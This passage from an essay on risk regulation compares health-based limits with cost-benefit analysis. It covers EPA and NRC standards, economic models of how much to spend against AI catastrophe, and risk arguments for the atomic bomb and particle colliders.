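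1. EPA wanted almost all young children to have less than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It calculated that the average child would then need to have no more than 15.
2. It attributed 12 of the 15 to sources other than air, such as old paint, which left 3 for air.
3. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 to the level in blood, so EPA set the limit for air at 1.5.

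Some studies put the contribution from other sources at 14.4. That figure would have left only 0.6 for air and led to a limit of 0.3, five times stricter. EPA rejected figures at the high end partly because they would lead to an "exceptionally stringent standard", which is hard to understand as a reason about health.

A second explanation is that the health review covers one pollutant at a time. Measures that reduce ozone also reduce fine particles, and EPA expected the reduction in particles to provide about two-thirds or more of the health benefits of its 2015 ozone limit. EPA did not use these side benefits to decide how much ozone was safe. A cost-benefit analysis includes them, and it also counts small gains to many people.

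Livermore and Revesz propose that EPA calculate both limits and adopt the stricter one. They read the Supreme Court as barring EPA only from using costs to weaken a standard, because nobody in the case had suggested using them to strengthen one. Guzy replies in *Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that this would open new grounds for lawsuits and could damage EPA's credibility in court. McGarity (2015) argues that the existing method is neither incoherent nor irrational. Guzy's practical worry seems serious to me, since industry could attack the cost-benefit figures as well as the health evidence, but it does not explain away the finding.

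### A floor that Congress revoked

The best-known American attempt to set a general level below which risks count as negligible concerned radioactive material. A law of January 1986 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) six months to set standards for exempting waste with so little radioactivity that it was "below regulatory concern". The NRC issued a first policy that year and a second in July 1990. The second, *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* (1990), describes when nuclear materials are so weakly radioactive that they do not need the usual controls.

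Opposition came within days. On 10 July, Senator Mitchell told the Senate that the policy was unsound and that the NRC should not be able to override states that wanted to protect their residents more, as quoted in the law review article *Below Regulatory Concern*. Two House bills would have let states regulate the waste that the NRC exempted, and one would have given local governments the same power, according to a letter to Congress from the agency's chairman (NRC, 1990). The NRC suspended the policy indefinitely in 1991. Congress revoked both policy statements in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew them in August 1993 (NRC, 1993).

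Congress asked for a floor and abolished it six years later. The objections quoted here were more about who was entitled to call the risk negligible than about its size. This floor threatened to stop states from demanding more than the federal agency did, whereas a floor that limited only the agency's demands would have left them free to do so.

Narrower exemptions have survived. People may possess small quantities of many radioactive materials without a licence, and The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that would revise the permitted quantities and exempt more uses. Because such exemptions cover listed materials and activities, they give opponents less to object to than a general statement about acceptable risk does.

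### Radiation limits since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, so no dose is entirely safe. He also ordered it to reconsider the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and to consider "determinate radiation limits". Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

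The NRC's proposal to replace ALARA, announced on 1 July 2026, keeps the linear model and the existing dose limits. The agency therefore rejected the idea of a safe dose but would loosen the duty to reduce doses below those limits.

That duty matters because the ceilings are fairly high. The limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). By a common estimate, every 2,000 person-rem (doses added up across people) causes one fatal cancer. At that rate, a person who received the full public limit would face an added risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure, and a worker who received 5 rem in a year would face about 1 in 400. Few people come close to these doses, partly because of ALARA.

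The proposal would also bring explicit prices into the lower tier. AIP reports that, for doses below 5 rem a year, operators could argue that a further precaution costs too much, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit. New shielding that spared ten workers 0.1 rem each would save one person-rem, so the operator could refuse to spend more than $5,200 on it. At one death per 2,000 person-rem, that limit equals $10.4 million per death avoided, almost exactly the usual value of a statistical life. ALARA already allowed for cost through the word "reasonably", so the change would replace a vague weighing of costs with something close to standard balancing.

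Supporters think the rule's vagueness was the problem. The industry has long complained that ALARA is costly and uncertain. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that the NRC chairman thinks clear requirements would help companies choose shielding and materials for new reactors. Supporters also expect doses to stay low without the rule, because areas with more radiation need restricted access and extra surveys, which make work there slow and expensive.

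Edwin Lyman of UCS points out that the NRC's proposed rule would let workers and the public receive higher doses to save the industry money, even though the NRC has reaffirmed that no dose is known to be safe. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the rule would also raise some limits on radioactive emissions, although existing operators would not have to change their programmes. Lyman's objection is strongest for new reactors, because their designers could save money on shielding from the start, whereas existing plants already have the equipment and habits in place.

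The public comment period closed on 31 August. By November the NRC had finished other parts of its overhaul, including new rules for licensing hearings (The National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), but the radiation rule was still a proposal.

### Bending the balance

Officials can also skew an analysis that openly includes costs. One way is through the choice of discount rate. In the figures for lead, switching between two ordinary rates reverses the ranking of the limits. Another way is to leave out benefits. Revesz, in *Destabilizing Environmental Regulation*, accuses the first Trump administration of a "selective embrace of co-benefits", the side benefits that made up most of the value of the ozone limit.

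EPA's January 2026 decision to stop pricing some of the health benefits of cleaner air went further. If the agency had analysed the 2015 ozone limit without pricing any of the health gains, it would have counted the $1.4 billion in costs but none of the $2.9 billion to $5.9 billion in benefits, and a rule that easily passed the test would have appeared to fail it. Even the low estimate of the benefits was twice the cost, so uncertainty about them is a reason to publish a wide range rather than to leave them out.

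A law that excludes costs gives some protection against this kind of manipulation, because the limit does not depend on the total. It gives less protection against the kind seen in the 1978 lead standard, where the important choice was a technical assumption about lead from paint and other sources.

### From routine exposure to rare disasters

All of these studies concern routine exposure, mostly to carcinogens. Even the dispute over ALARA is about everyday doses, not reactor accidents. This focus on routine exposure affects how much of the evidence applies to catastrophes.

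In 1975 EPA estimated that plants making vinyl chloride and its plastic caused 11 cancers a year, and that controls would cut that to about one every two years. An industry with a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,100 people also has an expected toll of 11 a year. But it has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and an industry with a tenth of the risk has about a 99 percent chance. After ten years without an accident, a regulator could hardly tell which of the two industries she was dealing with.

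The Superfund results may even be misleading when applied to catastrophic risk from AI. EPA spent too much on Superfund cleanups because it ignored the number of people exposed. If a catastrophe threatens a great many people but adds little to each person's risk, the same mistake would lead a regulator to require too little.

The findings about officials are more likely to carry over. The EPA weighed costs under a law that excluded them until an environmental group sued. After that, the agency's own published estimates showed which sources exceeded a risk of 1 in 10,000. For a rare disaster, an official who wants to avoid an expensive precaution can lower the estimated probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and outsiders will have much more trouble proving the new figure wrong.

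## What does cost-benefit analysis imply about AI catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis may support strict rules for catastrophic risks, although people often assume it leads to lax ones because companies use it to resist regulation. In the example of the imaginary plant, the safety system became worth buying once the death toll was high enough. An AI catastrophe could kill millions or billions of people, and the same arithmetic then supports very large spending on safety. But if AI also brings large enough benefits, this arithmetic can support accepting a substantial risk of extinction.

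### The price of a 1 percent risk

At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that this is more than a year's economic output per American, about $85,000. But the $100,000 is a one-time amount that covers decades of remaining life. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, it amounts to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

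This sum assumes that people would pay for a large reduction in risk at the same rate as for a tiny one, although each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. It also assumes that the money would remove the risk. Jones built a model that drops both assumptions. For a period of *T* years, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and at the end AI either kills everyone or never does. If they spend *x* on safety, the probability of extinction is

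*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*),

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case, *δ*₀ is 1 percent, *φ* is one half and *T* is ten years. One full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The people in the model care only about themselves and put no value on future generations.

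In Jones's baseline, the optimal spending to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so the baseline comes to about $4.9 trillion a year. The table shows how the optimal spending changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Extinction risk that remains |
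|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
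| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls when money buys little safety, and also when it buys so much that a smaller sum is enough. Spending drops to zero if the first dollar does too little good, which in the baseline happens when the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent.

Jones had no record of AI catastrophes to estimate these inputs from, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk of zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in nearly all the rest. The model therefore strongly supports heavy spending on average, but someone who thinks the risk is very small, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, can reasonably use the same model to conclude that spending nothing is best.

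Balancing is still less strict than a ceiling. The people in Jones's baseline face a 0.67 percent chance of extinction over the decade, or roughly 1 in 1,500 a year, even after spending almost $5 trillion a year. That is more than six times the British ceiling for members of the public, and unlimited spending would still leave an annual risk of 1 in 2,000. A regulator enforcing that ceiling would have to stop the technology until somebody found a safer way to build it. Jones's model doesn't include that option because it takes the development of AI as given.

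### A package that governments could buy

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for ordinary safety rules. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at about 1.85 percent over the next decade, which gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event.

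They then list precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and should, in their judgement, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation uses deliberately cautious figures:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
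3. If the government pays at once and the benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefit to Americans alive today, which is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main value of life, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

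Most of that money has little to do with AI. By their breakdown, about $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and no more than $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures also have better evidence behind them. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so measures that cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify $32 billion a year, even if they never prevented anything worse. Nobody can use past catastrophes to make the same argument for spending on AI.

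How much safety spending reduces the risk is probably the least certain input. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during the last stage before AI surpasses top human experts. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services in that period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. In Jones's baseline, a larger sacrifice by the whole economy lowers the probability by only a third of a percentage point. Gan describes the results as conditional on judgements about risk, so they show what would follow if safety research worked well but do not establish that it does.

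Shulman and Thornley leave out the people who might live in later centuries because counting them all would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They think no democratic government could keep its voters' support for such a policy. Including people in other countries, however, can change the result. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but would pass easily for a group of countries that shared the cost.

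### Putting the benefits of AI on the other side

The only cost considered so far is money spent on safety. Stopping or delaying AI would also sacrifice any benefits it might bring, and an earlier model compares that loss with the danger.

In the simplest version of its analysis, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it costs 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should go ahead with AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and they should stop at once.

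As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, so eventually they should stop running the AI even at the lower risk. When they should stop depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent risk.

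A second version treats extinction as a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves death rates | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For fairly cautious people, even unlimited wealth hardly changes how much risk of AI catastrophe is worth accepting, but longer lives change it a great deal. Additional years of life do not lose value as additional cars do, and they directly offset the chance of an early death.

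Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* about transformative AI, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They compare a world without it, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI either brings much faster growth or kills everyone. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk aversion of 2, a representative person would reject the technology unless the risk of immediate extinction was below about 1 in 100,000. If the risk instead kept rising as the economy grew, she would never accept the technology. With a risk aversion of 1, she would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction.

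With the same risk aversion of 2, people in Jones's model would accept a risk of nearly 5 percent. Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their published results fit a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People in their model are already so close to the greatest possible wellbeing that growth offers them almost nothing. Using Jones's value of life in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8 percent. Their result that people would refuse almost any risk is therefore hard to reconcile with how people value their lives in practice.

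Another of their results is more robust. Even with a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. A person can therefore consistently be willing to take a large gamble on AI and to give up most of her consumption to make it safer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives furthest. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains why even a 97 percent chance of extinction might be worth taking. If success gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of living that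 long is worth 42 years on average, which is more than the remaining life of someone with 40 years left. This comparison ignores much that Bostrom adds later, but he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tests, he favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Shulman and Thornley, like Bostrom, argue from the interests of people alive today. Their conclusion is compatible with his, though it sounds like the opposite, because theirs concerns spending on safety and his concerns giving up AI. But an average gain in life expectancy does not show that people consent to the risk. A healthy young person and a dying one would face the same gamble with very different amounts to gain, and neither could opt out.

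These models also describe what society should choose, but companies may choose differently. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race to build human-level AI even when they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Each firm may reason that the danger will come anyway if a rival wins. So a regulator cannot assume that a company has already weighed the costs and benefits to everyone else.

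### When extreme outcomes dominate

If disasters ten times as large are only one-fifth as likely, those with 1,000 deaths add twice as much to the expected toll as those with 100, and those with 10,000 add four times as much. The total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger disasters, so it depends mostly on events that nobody has ever seen.

The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem is a stronger version of this argument, applied to climate change. Because scientists have limited evidence about how bad warming could be, extreme outcomes remain more likely than a bell curve would suggest. If the harm to people also grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite. Weitzman concluded, in a summary quoted by Econlib, that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for outcomes that are catastrophic enough, even very improbable ones.

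William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs both assumptions, and that the second implies people would pay any amount to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. People don't behave that way, since they drive and accept dangerous jobs for modest extra pay.

Nordhaus's reply works well for the deaths of people now alive. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, a huge but finite sum, and a 1 percent chance of losing them all has an expected cost of $33 trillion, or about a year of US GDP. The problem returns if the analyst includes future generations, because nobody knows how many people there could be, so the result depends largely on any cap the analyst puts on their number.

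Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that even if averting each of several catastrophes would be worth its cost on its own, society should not necessarily avert them all. If preventing each of four catastrophes cost 30 percent of national income, a country could not pay to prevent all four, and each payment would make the next more painful. Jones's 15.8 percent for AI therefore cannot simply be added to similar sums for pandemics and nuclear war.

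Discounting can also weaken the case for precaution as the danger grows. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to live to enjoy the return on an investment. An analyst who bases the discount rate on people's behaviour may then recommend less prevention when people feel most threatened.

### Choosing without probabilities

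The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generally supports cost-benefit analysis but makes an exception for some catastrophes. When regulators cannot assign probabilities, he thinks they may sometimes follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepts a large margin of safety in such cases but wants regulators to find the cheapest way to achieve it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses his position to answer the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that regulating AI to prevent extinction would sacrifice extraordinary benefits.

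Maximin makes most sense when the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it means giving up fairly little. For example, a company might delay a model for a month to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. Without those conditions, the rule would require giving up any benefit, however large, for a slightly better worst case. It also gives no clear answer when both choices could end in disaster. Delay, for instance, might let a less careful rival build the system first, or leave people without a treatment for the next pandemic.

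Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) keeps probabilities but focuses on two mistakes a regulator can make: blocking a safe technology and allowing a harmful one. The expected cost of each mistake is its cost multiplied by its probability. The regulator should block the technology if the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is small relative to that of wrongly allowing it, allow it if the ratio is large, and wait and monitor if the ratio is in between. The width of this middle range depends on how well she can distinguish safe technologies from harmful ones using the available science. If she cannot distinguish them, the middle range disappears and she should avoid the mistake with the higher expected cost.

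If a system had a 1 percent chance of killing every American, the expected cost of wrongly allowing it would be about $33 trillion, so the regulator should block it unless the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is higher. This version of precaution is a form of balancing. Stricter versions let no benefit outweigh safety, so they work more like a ceiling on risk. Kaivanto doubts that regulators can learn these two costs through small supervised trials of general-purpose AI, because such models have too many uses for anyone to credibly list the consequences of a mistake.

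### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the probability first. If a precaution costs *C*, the catastrophe would kill *N* people, and *V* is the value of a statistical life, the precaution pays for itself when it cuts the probability of the catastrophe by at least

*C* / (*N* × *V*).

The regulator then only has to judge whether the precaution plausibly achieves that much. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this method for airport security, where nobody can say how often terrorists would otherwise succeed. The table shows the reduction needed if each life is valued at $10 million.

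| Cost of the precaution | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 330 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33 million |
| $10 billion | Must prevent a certain disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| $310 billion | Cannot pass | 1 in 32 | 1 in 11,000 |

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their whole package breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. The AI measures alone break even at about 1 in 65,000. The claim that they meet this threshold is far easier to defend than a precise estimate of the risk, although a sceptic could still deny that the measures would do anything.

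The cost of delaying a model has to include the benefits people lose by waiting. If a new model would add 1 percent to American GDP, holding it back for a month costs about $26 billion. To justify that cost, the delay must cut the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by about 0.26 percentage points. If the model would also have saved 5,000 lives in that month, the cost rises by $50 billion and the required reduction roughly triples.

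Break-even analysis becomes less useful as the assumed death toll rises, because almost any precaution might have a 1 in 33 million chance of preventing extinction, including many that are useless or distract engineers from better ones. Break-even analysis also cannot rank the precautions that pass. If two safeguards each cost $10 billion and the regulator can afford only one, the regulator still needs evidence about which reduces the risk more.

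## Can a risk of global catastrophe be negligible?

Suppose an activity has a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk is then one in a million a year, which British regulators call broadly acceptable. But with 8 billion people alive, the activity would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year, and cost-benefit analysis would value preventing them at $80 billion a year.

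Regulators wrote their limits for much smaller accidents. The table shows what happens when four of them are stretched to cover the whole world.

| Existing rule | Highest permitted chance of killing 8 billion people | Expected toll at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| British floor for individual risk | 1 in 1 million a year | 8,000 a year |
| British limit for 50 deaths, tightened in proportion to the death toll | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year |
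| American limit for rocket launches | 1 in 80 trillion per launch | 0.0001 per launch |
| Dutch squared rule | 1.6 in 10²³ a year | 1 in 8 trillion a year |

The first rule is too loose because it doesn't account for how many people share the risk. The second and third give every death equal weight, so they permit the same expected number of deaths from a global catastrophe as from a small accident. But regulators chose that limit for a single industrial site or rocket. A technology that serves the whole world would face the same limit as a chemical plant, although its benefits may be far larger.

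The Dutch government wanted to penalise large accidents more heavily, but its reasoning does not show that the penalty should keep growing at the same rate up to 8 billion deaths. If it did, the average wait for a catastrophe of that size at the permitted limit would be over four trillion times the age of the universe. Nobody could demonstrate that any activity is that safe, so enforcing the rule would ban every activity it covers.

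Scientists have had to decide in practice whether a small chance of worldwide disaster was small enough, and they seldom began with a limit.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), the physicist Hans Bethe recalls working through the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

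A reaction can spread only if it heats the surrounding air faster than that air loses energy. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses always exceed the gains. A bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of kelvin, but Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, explains that even at 11 billion kelvin, the reaction would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost.

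The well-known limit of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth exceeded about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

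There are good reasons to doubt this account. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events at least 14 years earlier, and the 1946 report compares energy gains with losses but contains no probability of disaster. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Elsewhere in Buck's article, Compton says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which does not suggest that he had a numerical limit in mind. Horgan's retelling also changes the number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

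In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected the article, though he died only three years after it appeared. Kent also reports that Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Either way, the figure is poor evidence that the Manhattan Project applied a risk threshold. The physicists went ahead because they thought they had shown that the reaction could not sustain itself.

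They were a little less certain in writing than Bethe was later. The 1946 report left open a "distant" possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Soon after the war, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". The remaining doubt was about whether the argument covered every way the reaction might spread, which a calculation of energy losses could not settle.

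### Particle colliders

The next scientists to face the question did publish numbers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that colliding gold nuclei might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert ordinary matter on contact until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, as well as evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

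That evidence puts only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk may well be zero. A team led by Arnon Dar calculated that the chance of rapid destruction was at most 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. Brookhaven's own reviewers, led by Wit Busza, obtained upper bounds from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

The first version of Brookhaven's review described even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a "comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase, tightened the bound tenfold, and added that they were not trying to decide what upper limit was acceptable (quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). As Kent understands it, the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

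Dar's team made a similar slip when it wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the true risk equaled the team's bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent.

Kent wanted to know what bound would be good enough, and derived one in steps:

1. Treat the bound as if it were the true probability. If people would refuse to go ahead at that probability, the bound alone does not reassure them.
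2. Multiply it by the number of people alive. Dar's bound of 1 in 50 million, times 6 billion people, gives 120 expected deaths.
3. Ask whether society would allow an experiment that was certain to kill that many people. Kent thinks RHIC would never have been approved if it were certain to kill 120. For anyone averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad.
4. Compare existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board sought to keep the risk from a nuclear waste site, where an accident might kill about five people, below one in a million a year. The same expected toll for 6 billion people implies a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.
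5. Add future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the next billion years, extinction costs 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to about 1 in 10²² a year.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Álvaro de Rújula, who led a similar review for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without a step like this, a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth would look no worse than the same chance of killing one person.

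The fourth step is weaker. The board stopped asking for general improvements at one in a million and used the same level as its limit for certain rare natural events, but its overall ceiling was ten times higher. Five deaths multiplied by one in a million is 0.000005 expected deaths a year, worth $50 at the usual value of a statistical life. That is a sensible level below which to treat a risk as negligible, but as a ceiling it would forbid a worldwide risk even if the benefits were enormous.

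Kent partly accepts this objection. Benefits might justify a collider whose risk was above his limit, but they could not make that risk negligible, and the public had heard that it was negligible. If Dar's bound were the true risk, defenders of RHIC would have had to argue that its physics was worth 120 lives, or $1.2 billion.

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed another limit, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of human extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so that risk is perhaps 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. Engineers may also learn to deflect asteroids, which would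 tighten the limit for reasons unrelated to the collider.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Kent's own paper contained an error that doubled the reviewers' most pessimistic bound, and he did not correct it until 2015. The error did not affect his argument, but small errors matter more when a safety case depends on a very small probability.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

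*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. For this reader, the overall risk is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

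An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in the top journals. Dar's strangelet argument had around 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have around a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error. Experts also make errors when they know that the stakes are high. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

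Reviewers had missed a flaw in the case for RHIC. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would be on a planet that had escaped them. The pair's corrected bound on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the collider still looked safe, but nobody knew this bound when it started running.

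The possibility of a flaw in the argument dominates the risk only when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance of disaster if there is one, exceeds the reported probability. The chance of disaster given a flaw is usually close to a guess. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues instead worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought the physicists needed an argument for a figure that low, and the safety report did not supply one.

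I find this too demanding for the LHC, because a mistake in one calculation does not make an otherwise implausible disaster likely. But it does show that extremely small published probabilities mean little. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. If the argument for safety had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the real risk would be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were less than 1 in 10³⁶.

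Several independent arguments give more assurance than one. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons to dismiss the danger from black holes: several theories predict that they would evaporate at once; any that did not evaporate should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left dangerous ones trapped in the Earth; and if they could lose their charge, dense stars would have disappeared long ago. All three arguments would have to fail before the danger became serious. If catastrophe is assumed whenever every argument fails, physicists would need five arguments to reach Kent's limit of 1 in 10¹⁵, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and no assumptions in common, but arguments about the same physics usually share some assumptions.

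Critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method and find that even if it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk reported in their example should rise to about one in 10 million.

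### Samples from Mars

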